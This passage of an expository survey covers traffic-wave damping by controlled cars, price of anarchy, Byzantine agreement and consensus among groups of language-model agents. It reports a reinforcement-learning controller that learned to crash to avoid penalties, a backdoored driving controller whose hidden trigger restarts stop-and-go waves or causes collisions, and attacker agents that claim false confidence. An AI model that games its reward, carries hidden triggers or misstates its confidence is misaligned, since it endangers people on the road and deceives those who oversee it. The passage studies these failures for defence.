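where $\Delta v_-$ is the closing speed, or zero if the car isn't closing in, and $d_k$ is a braking rate. Above the largest threshold, the car drives at $U$. Between the largest and the middle one, the commanded speed falls from $U$ to the speed of the car ahead, if that is lower. It then falls to zero at the smallest threshold. With no closing speed, the thresholds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres. At a closing speed of 3 m/s they rise to 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres, so the car starts to slow much earlier.

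Stern and colleagues varied $U$ during the run:

| Phase | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Throughput (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave present, no control | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| $U$ = 6.5 m/s | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| $U$ = 7.0 m/s | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| $U$ = 7.5 m/s | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| $U$ = 8.0 m/s | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| $U$ = 7.5 m/s again | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
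| Control switched off | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

In the best phase, the cars used 42.5% less fuel than during the wave, and throughput was 14.1% higher. When the controlled car's target speed was 8.0 m/s, which was faster than the traffic, it kept having to slow down and the wave came back. A wave also came back after the team switched the controller off.

Results from the best phase somewhat overstate the controller's benefit. When the team returned to the same speed later, the fuel saving was 32% and the gain in throughput was 6%. Throughput was highest after control ended, so the evidence that the controller increased throughput is weaker than the evidence that it reduced fuel use and braking.

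In another run, a trained driver controlled the car instead of an automated system, trying to hold a speed that an observer had calculated from the previous lap. Fuel use fell by 22.1% and throughput rose by 9.8%. Another controller needed no outside information because it estimated the right speed from the car's own average speed over the past 38 seconds. It cut fuel use by 28.1%, but throughput fell by 2.5%.

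One controlled car in 21 is a compliance share of under 5%. On a ring, though, every wave comes back to the controlled car, which can weaken it again on each pass, and nobody can overtake or cut in. Ring-road experiments also had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real motorways typically have, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026).

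### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and companies put about 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. As *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes, a central server used live traffic data to send each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in each car adjusted the cruise control. The cars controlled only their speed and following distance, while people steered.

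Most of the cars were Nissans with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that early versions rewarded the simulated car for saving its own fuel. Some of these controllers learned to crash to avoid further penalties, and those that did save fuel for the car saved none for the traffic as a whole. The team then based the reward on the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. Fuel economy rose by 27% for the controlled car and 20% for the whole simulated group. The team also gave the controller more information and a longer horizon, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

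Along 4.2 miles of road, 276 cameras recorded the movements of all vehicles. Because traffic varied too much from day to day to compare days with and without controlled cars, Jang and colleagues compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled car than further back. In slower traffic, a measure of the joint spread of speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres (10.23) than between 300 and 600 metres (14.40).

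Vehicles close behind a controlled car also had lower estimated fuel use per unit of time, but they were driving more slowly. A slower car can burn less per minute without burning less per mile, so smoothing may account for only part of the difference. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give no percentage saving for the road test, but Ji and colleagues cite field data from Jang's team as showing a saving of 12–16%.

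In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) studied one Toyota in the fleet that ran a different controller. As it passed through a wave, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, among those up to 400 metres behind. The wave continued undamped two lanes over, where there was no controlled car.

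Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the Toyota. Over the whole 1,000 metres behind it, the variance was only 22% lower than in front, and over 1,400 metres it was 5% higher. This is what one would expect if each human driver enlarges any remaining disturbance. Keeping a whole road free of oscillations takes a steady supply of cars like the Toyota.

The published comparisons from the CIRCLES experiment show local smoothing of traffic, not a fuel saving for all vehicles. Hayat and colleagues had expected controlled cars to make up about 1–3% of traffic. The measurements therefore don't establish the claim on Vanderbilt University's project web page, *CIRCLES*, that the experiment demonstrated that controlling about 5% of traffic can smooth waves and save fuel for everyone.

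### What simulations add to the road test

Simulations can run the same traffic with and without controlled cars, which was not possible on the road. When Jang and colleagues replayed congested traffic recorded on Interstate 24 in simulation, fuel economy rose by 9.1% with 4% of the cars using the controller they later deployed. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related controller on six recorded journeys. In each test, a lead car replayed the journey with 200 simulated cars behind it. The table gives the gain in miles per gallon for three of these journeys.

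| Recorded traffic | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4%, with lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing (journey 1) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Fast and slow stretches (journey 5) | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Many stop-and-go waves (journey 6) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

In the traffic with the most waves, controlling 4% of the cars produced more than two thirds of the gain from controlling 10%. With lane changes, it produced more than four fifths. The first few controlled cars produce most of the gain, and each additional one adds less because the remaining waves are smaller.

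Lane changes can reduce the benefit of controlled cars because a controlled car has to leave a gap in front of it, and other drivers move into the gap. These drivers do not follow the protocol, but they are not trying to disrupt it. Even so, their lane changes halved the benefit in the fifth journey when 4% of cars were controlled. The larger gaps also lower throughput, which fell by 5% in the sixth journey with lane changes and the same share of controlled cars.

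The controller's performance dropped less when it lost its central guidance. In the sixth journey without lane changes, the gain fell only from 20.0% to 16.9% when the cars had no target speeds from the server. This matters in practice because the server on Interstate 24 went offline for about ten minutes one day and responded slowly or not at all the next.

Ji and colleagues estimated how far emissions on the Interstate 24 motorway could fall if vehicles drove more smoothly. They used nine weeks of traffic measurements to reconstruct the paths that cars would have taken. For each path, they calculated the smoothest version that had the same start, end and journey time and never fell more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind the original. Smoothing reduced the calculated carbon dioxide emissions from cars by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was about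 twice as large. These reductions assume ideal smoothing, and the study did not show that any particular share of controlled cars would achieve them.

### Road capacity and the square of the compliance share

Automated cars could also let a road carry more traffic by following one another closely. Suppose an automated car can follow another automated car 0.9 seconds behind, because the two can exchange signals and brake together, but every other pair of cars needs 1.8 seconds. If a share $c$ of cars are automated and they are mixed at random, the chance that a given car and the one ahead are both automated is $c^2$. The average time between cars is then

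$$\bar h = 1.8 - 0.9\,c^2 \text{ seconds},$$

and the lane carries $3600/\bar h$ cars per hour. With no automated cars that is 2,000, with half it is about 2,290, and with all it is 4,000.

The time saved grows with the square of the share of cars that comply, because each saving needs two compliant cars in a row. When 10% of cars are automated, only 1% of pairs of consecutive cars can drive closer together, and capacity rises by 0.5%. Early adopters therefore gain almost nothing from their equipment, whereas in damping traffic waves the first controlled cars bring the largest gains.

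The share of short gaps also depends on how the automated cars are arranged. If they all drive in one long group, nearly every automated car follows another, so the share approaches $c$ instead of $c^2$.

| Share of automated cars | Capacity gain, mixed at random | Capacity gain, all in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 14% | 33% |
| 75% | 39% | 60% |
| 90% | 68% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

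At 50% adoption, automated cars travelling in groups of ten would raise capacity by 29%. But if automated and human-driven cars alternated, no automated car would follow another and capacity would not increase. The same adoption rate can therefore raise capacity by anywhere from zero to a third, depending on how the cars are arranged.

A lane reserved for automated cars would bring them together, but damping traffic waves requires spreading them out among human drivers, because a wave grows with each human driver it passes. No single arrangement of a half-automated fleet is best both for damping waves and for uses that need the automated cars close together.

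### Route choice and the price of anarchy

Drivers who choose the quickest route for themselves can make everyone's journey longer. The price of anarchy measures this waste as the total travel time when every driver acts selfishly, divided by the lowest possible total travel time.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers can take either of two roads between the same places. One is long but never congested, so it always takes an hour. The other is short but gets congested, taking $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The short road never takes longer than the long one, so selfish drivers all choose it, and everyone spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, those on the long road would still spend an hour, but those on the short road would spend 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. This is the lowest possible average, so the price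 of anarchy is $1/0.75 = 4/3$.

Now suppose that a share $c$ of drivers obey a route planner and the rest please themselves. As long as $c$ is at most one half, the planner should send all the obedient drivers down the long road. The average time is

$$c\cdot 1 + (1-c)(1-c) = 1 - c + c^2.$$

If more than half obey, the planner keeps half of all traffic on each road and can rotate the obedient drivers between them.

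| Share who obey | Average time (hours) | Obedient drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | – | 1 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |

If a quarter of drivers comply, traffic as a whole gets three quarters of the possible time saving, and if half comply, it gets all of it. But until more than half comply, those who do gain nothing, while the other drivers get faster journeys because of them. Even with full compliance, any one driver who stopped complying and always took the short road would save 15 minutes on average.

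A driver who takes the long road only makes room for somebody else, so without payments, tolls or enforcement, more and more drivers are likely to stop complying, even though nobody wants the scheme to fail. Wave damping mostly avoids this problem because a car that damps waves also gets a smoother journey itself.

### When automated cars take up less room

In ordinary traffic, where delays rise in proportion to the number of cars on each road, Pigou's $4/3$ is the worst case for any network. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, proved that no such limit holds when human-driven and automated cars share the roads. This is because an automated car that can follow closely adds less to congestion, and how much less can vary from road to road. Total delay therefore depends on which cars use each road as well as how many.

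A small change to Pigou's example shows how bad this can get. The long road still takes one hour. The short road now takes

$$10x + 0.1y \text{ hours},$$

where $x$ is the amount of human-driven traffic on it and $y$ the amount of automated traffic. In total there are 0.1 units of human-driven traffic and 1 unit of automated traffic. If all the human drivers took the long road and all the automated cars the short one, the human drivers would spend an hour and the automated cars six minutes. The total would be $0.1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

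Selfish human drivers leave the long road for the faster short road until the short road also takes an hour. Every trip then takes an hour on either road. The total travel time is 1.1, which is 5.5 times the total under the best routing. If we replace 10 and 0.1 with $n$ and $1/n$, and the 0.1 units of human-driven traffic with $1/n$, the ratio becomes $(n+1)/2$, which has no upper limit.

What keeps the price of anarchy bounded is a limit on how differently the two kinds of car affect a road. Suppose each road's delay is $t + ax + by$, and let $k$ be the largest ratio between $a$ and $b$, in either direction, on any road. For a given road, write $f$ for the number of cars, $L = ax + by$ for the delay they add and $m$ for the smaller of $a$ and $b$. A star marks the best possible routing. Selfish drivers have already chosen their quickest routes, so moving them to the best routing while holding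 delays fixed can't save time:

$$\sum (t+L)f \le \sum (t+L)f^*.$$

Since $L \le kmf$ and $mf^* \le L^*$, each road also satisfies

$$Lf^* \le \frac{L^2}{4km} + km(f^*)^2 \le \tfrac14 Lf + kL^*f^*.$$

Summing over all roads gives $C \le \tfrac14 C + kC^*$, where $C$ is the total travel time under selfish routing and $C^*$ is the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is at most $4k/3$. If the two kinds of car are identical, $k = 1$ and the bound is the familiar $4/3$. If an automated car takes up half as much road as a human-driven one everywhere, $k = 2$ and the bound is about 2.7.

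The example also shows that a high compliance share can fail to shorten anyone's trip. Suppose a planner controls every automated car, which is 91% of the traffic. If it sends them all down the short road, human drivers join them until that road takes an hour. If it sends them down the long road, they spend an hour there. Every car spends an hour either way. If the planner instead controlled only the human drivers, the other 9%, it could recover the entire loss. Pigou's original network has only one kind of car, so it can't show that the benefit depends on which cars comply as well as how many.

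### Turning the controlled car against the traffic

A car that can calm the traffic behind it can also disturb it. With the 5% amplification used earlier, an adversarial car that varied its speed by 1 m/s would cause the car 25 places behind it to vary by about 3.4 m/s. The adversarial car would not need to break any traffic law, and most of the swing would come from the drivers behind it reacting as usual.

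*Stop-and-Go* (2020) studies how an attacker could compromise a car whose owner means well, by planting a backdoor in its learned controller. The controller behaves normally until a particular pattern of speeds and gaps triggers a hidden response, which can restart stop-and-go waves or drive the car into the one ahead. On a simulated ring road, the untampered controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds and left all the cars moving at a nearly uniform 3.8 m/s. A tampered controller that performs as well in normal traffic would pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

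Wave damping needs few compliant cars because each one influences many others, so an attacker also needs to corrupt only a few. If the cars all run the same software, a single backdoor could affect the whole fleet.

### From efficiency to safety

Fuel use, throughput and travel time are all averages, and an average can improve when only some cars comply. The closest measure of safety in these experiments is hard braking on the ring, which fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre. Less hard braking probably means fewer rear-end collisions, but the experiments were far too small to test that. The Interstate 24 fleet drove about 22,750 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles, so ordinary cars driving the same distance would most likely have had none.

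Wave damping can also create hazards. Ji and colleagues note that large gaps can lead other drivers to cut in and impatient ones to tailgate, and that both happened in earlier field experiments.

The controlled car's own protection is close to a unilateral guarantee, but it depends on assumptions about other cars. Hayat and colleagues describe their safety module as keeping the car safe whatever the car in front does, but the module calculates the highest safe speed from an assumed limit on how hard that car can brake, as RSS does for the following distance. It also requires that nobody makes an unsafe lane change.

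At short gaps, safety depends far more on how the car in front brakes. At 30 m/s, five-metre cars whose front bumpers are 0.9 seconds apart have 22 metres between them. Suppose the protocol limits both cars to braking at 6 m/s², and the rear car takes half a second to respond, then brakes at that limit. If the front car also brakes at 6 m/s², they stop 7 metres apart. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the rear car hits it at a relative speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h). With the ordinary gap of 1.8 seconds, the rear car would stop 15 metres behind the front car even if the front car braked at 8 m/s².

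## Reaching agreement when some machines are faulty or hostile

No machine can reach agreement alone. Computers that keep copies of the same ledger have to record the same payments in the same order, and the redundant computers in an aircraft have to act on the same altitude reading. Computer scientists have designed protocols for such tasks with threshold guarantees, which hold against Byzantine (faulty or hostile) agents up to an exact, provable limit. Groups of small language models have often failed to agree even when every member was trying to cooperate. In one set of experiments, ordinary code that filtered the models' messages fixed most of the problem.

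### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. A protocol solves the problem if all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if they obey the commander's order whenever the commander is loyal.

In a computer system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the processors that read it. Even if every processor is connected to the same wire, a faulty sensor can send a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

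With three generals and unsigned messages, a single traitor can defeat any protocol. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. More rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor who lies consistently can still make the two cases look the same.

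Larger groups face the same limit. Suppose some protocol let $3f$ generals withstand $f$ traitors. Three generals could then run it, each playing the parts of $f$ generals. A single traitor among the three would control only $f$ parts, which the protocol can withstand, so the three could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. Any protocol with unsigned messages therefore needs at least $3f+1$ participants to withstand $f$ traitors. Lamport and his colleagues showed that requiring only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower this number.

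Four generals can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each then obeys the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two copies of the true order and only one false version. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

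To withstand more traitors, the generals must also pass on reports of reports. The original protocol takes 9 messages with four generals and one traitor, 156 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors.

### What signatures and deadlines change

If nobody can forge a signature, a traitor can no longer misquote an order. Lieutenants can also detect a commander who sends contradictory orders, because they exchange the orders they receive and find his signature on both. In the signed protocol of Lamport and colleagues, each lieutenant adds his signature to any order that is new to him and passes it on. Once an order carries enough signatures, at least one of them must belong to a loyal lieutenant, who has already sent it to everybody else. However many traitors there are, all loyal lieutenants therefore end up with the same set of orders and apply the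 same rule to choose one.

Signatures ensure that loyal generals make the same decision, but that decision may still be a bad one. If the group is meant to follow the opinion of its loyal members, the traitors must not outnumber them. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) describes a system in which some language models write answers and others score them. The system uses signed messages and assumes an honest majority in both groups.

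The signed protocol also needs a deadline, after which a missing message counts as a fault. If messages can take any length of time, nobody can tell a faulty or hostile machine that stays silent from a working one with a slow connection. The one-third limit then applies again, even with signatures. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that widely used protocols such as PBFT, HotStuff and Tendermint rely on cryptography and still tolerate fewer than $n/3$ Byzantine machines.

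The reason is that two goals conflict. Safety means the machines never make a wrong decision, such as approving two contradictory payments. Liveness means they eventually decide, so a protocol that never decides anything is safe but lacks liveness.

Suppose a decision needs $q$ votes from $n$ machines, $f$ of which are Byzantine. Two contradictory decisions would need $q$ votes each, so at least $2q-n$ machines would have to vote for both. Honest machines never vote for both, so contradictory decisions are impossible if $2q-n>f$. But the Byzantine machines may never vote, and the honest machines can reach $q$ votes on their own only if $q\le n-f$. Both conditions can hold only if $n>3f$.

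With ten machines, the choice of $q$ has these effects:

| Votes needed | Byzantine machines that safety survives | Silent machines that liveness survives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

Requiring every machine to agree before the system decides prevents contradictory decisions as long as at least one machine is honest. But a single silent machine can then block every decision, so liveness, the guarantee that the system eventually decides, holds only if every machine follows the protocol. Which failure is worse depends on the task, since a payment system can usually stop for an hour but an aircraft's flight computers can't.

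Even below the one-third limit, liveness depends on the network. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine might crash. Practical protocols are therefore designed to be safe at all times but to guarantee progress only while messages arrive reasonably promptly.

An attacker can also delay a decision without breaking safety. In many protocols, one machine leads each round by proposing a decision for the others to vote on, and a Byzantine leader can waste the round. Several such leaders in a row waste several rounds. Jo considers this especially serious for language models because each round takes so long. Jo's system avoids this by having no leader.

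All of these proofs divide the machines into those that may do anything and those that follow the protocol exactly. A loyal machine with a software bug belongs to the first group and uses up part of the allowance $f$. The threshold guarantee thus still requires perfect compliance from more than two thirds of the machines. (Protection against participants who deviate only when it pays is the subject of robust equilibria.)

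### Ignoring the most extreme neighbours

In many networks, each agent can communicate only with its neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives two classical conditions for agreement in such a network. Fewer than a third of the agents must be Byzantine, and their number must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is roughly the number of agents whose removal would split the network. But protocols that work under these conditions typically need each agent to know the network's layout, and they take a lot of computation.

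A simpler rule suits agents that only have to settle on a common number, such as sensors agreeing on a temperature. If each agent keeps replacing its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values, one agent that never changes its value can pull all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyze a repair called W-MSR, for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. In each round, an agent that expects at most $f$ bad neighbours does the following:

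1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the $f$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

For example, suppose an agent with the value 20 and $f=1$ receives 10, 18, 25 and 50. It discards 10 and 50, then moves to the equally weighted average of 18, 20 and 25, which is 21. The result would have been the same if the neighbour that sent 50 had sent a million instead.

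On any network, no honest agent can leave the range of the honest agents' starting values. If a false high value survives the trimming, the agent must have discarded $f$ values at least as high. At most $f$ neighbours are bad, including the one whose value survived, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour, and the false value is no higher than that one.

Agreement is harder to ensure. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four agents and no attackers. Each agent is linked to the other three members of its own group and to two members of the other group. One group starts at the value $a$ and the other at $b$. With $f=2$, every agent discards both values from the other group as extreme, so no agent ever changes its value. The network has a connectivity of 5, so connectivity doesn't reliably predict whether this rule will work.

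Agreement depends on whether some agent hears directly from enough agents outside its own group. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement against $f$ Byzantine ones exactly when the links among the honest agents form an $(f+1)$-robust network. Designers don't know in advance which agents will be honest, but they can meet this condition by making the whole network $(2f+1)$-robust.

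In a fully connected network, the condition reduces to the one-third limit. A fully connected network of $m$ agents has robustness $m/2$, rounded up, so the $n-f$ honest agents form an $(f+1)$-robust network exactly when $n>3f$.

Checking an arbitrary network for this kind of robustness is coNP-complete, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes, so no known method is fast for all large networks. Building a robust network is easier, since a designer can start with a small robust core and link each new member to enough existing ones.

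*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the proof by computer and found that it was missing several steps and that the main theorem was imprecisely worded.

Under W-MSR, an attacker can also draw the honest agents to any value within the range of their starting values by picking that value and never changing it. If the honest agents start between 0 and 50, the guarantee that they will end within that range therefore rules out very little.

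### Can language models agree on a number?

Language models don't follow a fixed formula, so none of these proofs automatically applies to them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of language models could still reach agreement. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counted as valid agreement if all honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

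The agents ran on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, they often failed:

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without any mention of traitors | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warning of possible traitors | 59.1% |

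The agents could have solved this version of the task in one round by following a simple rule, that everyone adopts the number of the first agent on the list. But the prompt gave them only the goal of helping the group agree, and told them to consider what most agents were proposing. The experiment therefore tested whether the models could find a convention together, which is harder than following a given protocol.

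Mentioning traitors lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of agreement by 16 percentage points, even though no traitors were present. The runs that did reach agreement took about twice as long.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of attackers. Even one attacker sharply reduced the rate of agreement. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most failures were timeouts, so the attackers damaged liveness far more than safety.

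The voting rule probably contributed to the timeouts. Attackers were told in their prompt that a vote to continue was usually best. If three or four of them followed this advice, the game could stop only if all eight honest agents voted to stop, so one hesitant agent was enough to cause a timeout. The honest agents' instructions also included a misleading line, which said that all agents must propose the same value to win. A single attacker can prevent that forever. The winning conditions further down required only the honest agents to propose the same value.

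The experiment tested only two small models from one family and one attack strategy. The attackers couldn't send different messages to different agents, which is the tactic that prevents three generals from reaching agreement, so unrestricted attackers might have done more damage. But Qwen3-14B did so much better than Qwen3-8B that current frontier models may do the task easily.

More recent work suggests that results vary widely between models. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found large differences in how often models reach consensus, and most open-source models did so less often than humans. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that a standard measure of network connectivity did not explain the outcome. With four of the eight models tested, the population confidently adopted false claims,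 so agreement alone is a poor sign that a group of models is right.

### Putting a filter around the models

If models are bad at ignoring attackers, ordinary code can do it for them. Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, with 15 honest agents and a growing number of attackers, all using Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The agents exchanged only numbers, which ruled out attacks through the wording of messages. The attack was divided equally between pushing high and pushing low, to split the honest agents.

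With 15 honest agents, the classical limit allows up to seven attackers. The unaided models fell short of this limit from the start, and they agreed steadily less often as attackers joined. When Anand and Pappas added a filter that removed the highest and lowest numbers before each model received the rest, much as W-MSR does, the rate of agreement rose to about 100%.

The filter doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers. In one test it always removed six numbers from each end:

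| Attackers | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the gap is large. The filter helped even without attackers, probably because it gave the models a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

The filter also kept working with more than seven attackers, where no protocol can guarantee success. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that some attack would succeed. These attackers didn't know about the filter and sent extreme values, which it removes. An attacker whose values stayed within the honest range could get past it.

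The filter does not restore the guarantee either, because the proofs for trimming rules assume that each agent computes its next value from the remaining numbers by a fixed formula, and here a language model still picked that value. If ordinary code did that step too, the proof would apply again, and the models would only have to supply the starting values. That seems the safer design for decisions that can be put in this form.

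### Why 85.7% faulty agents don't break the limit

Zheng and colleagues report a method that works with six faulty agents out of seven, or 85.7%. Each agent answers a question, and the method estimates the agent's confidence, either by asking the model or by training a classifier on the model's internal activations. Agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In a fully connected group, the version that uses activations raised the share of agents with the correct answer from 14.3% to 100%.

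The six "Byzantine" agents, however, were weaker models with the same helpful instructions as the honest agent, not attackers. In one case, for example, they were GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. The test used ten questions per subject, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. Even so, in the fully connected test where models stated their own confidence, 70% of the answers to the mathematics questions were right before the agents had exchanged anything. That is nearly five correct agents out of seven on average, although only one was supposed to be honest.

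The one-third limit applies to a different problem from the one Zheng's team studied. A lieutenant can't tell from the orders "attack" and "retreat" themselves which one the commander gave, so he can only compare reports. An agent can check the answer to a mathematics question, and if it can recognize a correct solution, it needs only one neighbour to propose it, however many others are wrong. The limit also covers every possible attack and requires all honest agents to make the same decision, whereas Zheng's team measured the accuracy of agents that were trying to answer correctly.

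An obvious attack on this method is to lie about one's confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, using attackers that gave wrong answers and claimed full confidence. They compared the method with their own, Self-Anchored Consensus, which adapts W-MSR to written answers. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores the confidence they claim. It discards up to $f$ of the answers it rates below its own, starting with the worst, then reconsiders its answer using the rest.

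The table shows how the accuracy of the stronger honest agents changed over six rounds in fully connected groups of seven. All three tests consist of mathematics problems.

| Test | Stronger model | Attackers | Claimed confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

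A single lying agent ruined the method based on claimed confidence. Self-Anchored Consensus withstood attacks far better, even when three of the seven agents, more than a third, were attackers. But in two of the three tests, the stronger agents would have done better answering alone. The weaker honest agents gained more from the exchange, rising from 42% to 55% on MATH-500. With seven agents, six rounds of scoring and revising also increase the number of model calls from 7 to 91.

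Lee and colleagues require the network to be $(f+1)$-robust. This ensures that discarding messages never splits the network, and that every agent keeps at least one answer it rates no lower than the worst answer from a reliable agent. It doesn't ensure that the agents agree. W-MSR's guarantee of agreement requires a $(2f+1)$-robust network, which takes at least 13 agents when $f=3$.

The outcome then depends on how well each agent judges answers. Lee's team tested only groups of seven or nine agents, one kind of attack, and questions with a definite correct answer. They warn that an overconfident agent may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores, discard them, and keep its own wrong answer.

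## Mechanisms that survive some irrational or malicious players

The agreement protocols in the last section work only if most machines follow them exactly. This is often a fair assumption, because somebody programs the machines. But people and companies decide for themselves, as Eliaz (2002) points out in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, so a planner has to give them a reason to follow the rules. Economists call a set of rules designed for such players a mechanism. It turns what the players report or do into an outcome. The standard theory assumes that every player then acts in its own best interest. Its guarantees are therefore universal guarantees, but they require every player to be rational rather than to follow a protocol.

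### What a Nash equilibrium leaves out

Most of these guarantees rest on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change theirs. Two players might still gain by changing together, and a player who changes might still hurt those who don't.

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates both gaps with small games. In the first, every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. All choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets nothing. But any two players can double their payoff by switching together.

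An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) distinguishes two versions. The ordinary version rules out only deviations that benefit the coalition as a whole without making any member worse off. Strong $k$-resilience also rules out deviations in which one member gains at the expense of the others. The strong version is the relevant one if one owner controls several players and will sacrifice some of them.

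Halpern's other game is a negotiation among $n$ players. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$, because no deviation can give anyone more than 2. But if a single player leaves for no good reason, the players who stay get 0 instead of 2.

A set of strategies is *t-immune* if the players who keep to it are no worse off when up to $t$ others deviate in any way at all. Write $\sigma$ for the strategies, $T$ for the group of deviating players, $\tau_T$ for whatever they do instead, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The condition is that

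$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma)$$

for every player $i$ outside $T$, every group $T$ of at most $t$ players, and every $\tau_T$. Staying at the negotiating table is not even 1-immune. Immunity is a threshold guarantee for the players who comply, and immunity against all $n-1$ others would be a unilateral guarantee. Resilience only gives a reason to expect that self-interested players will comply.

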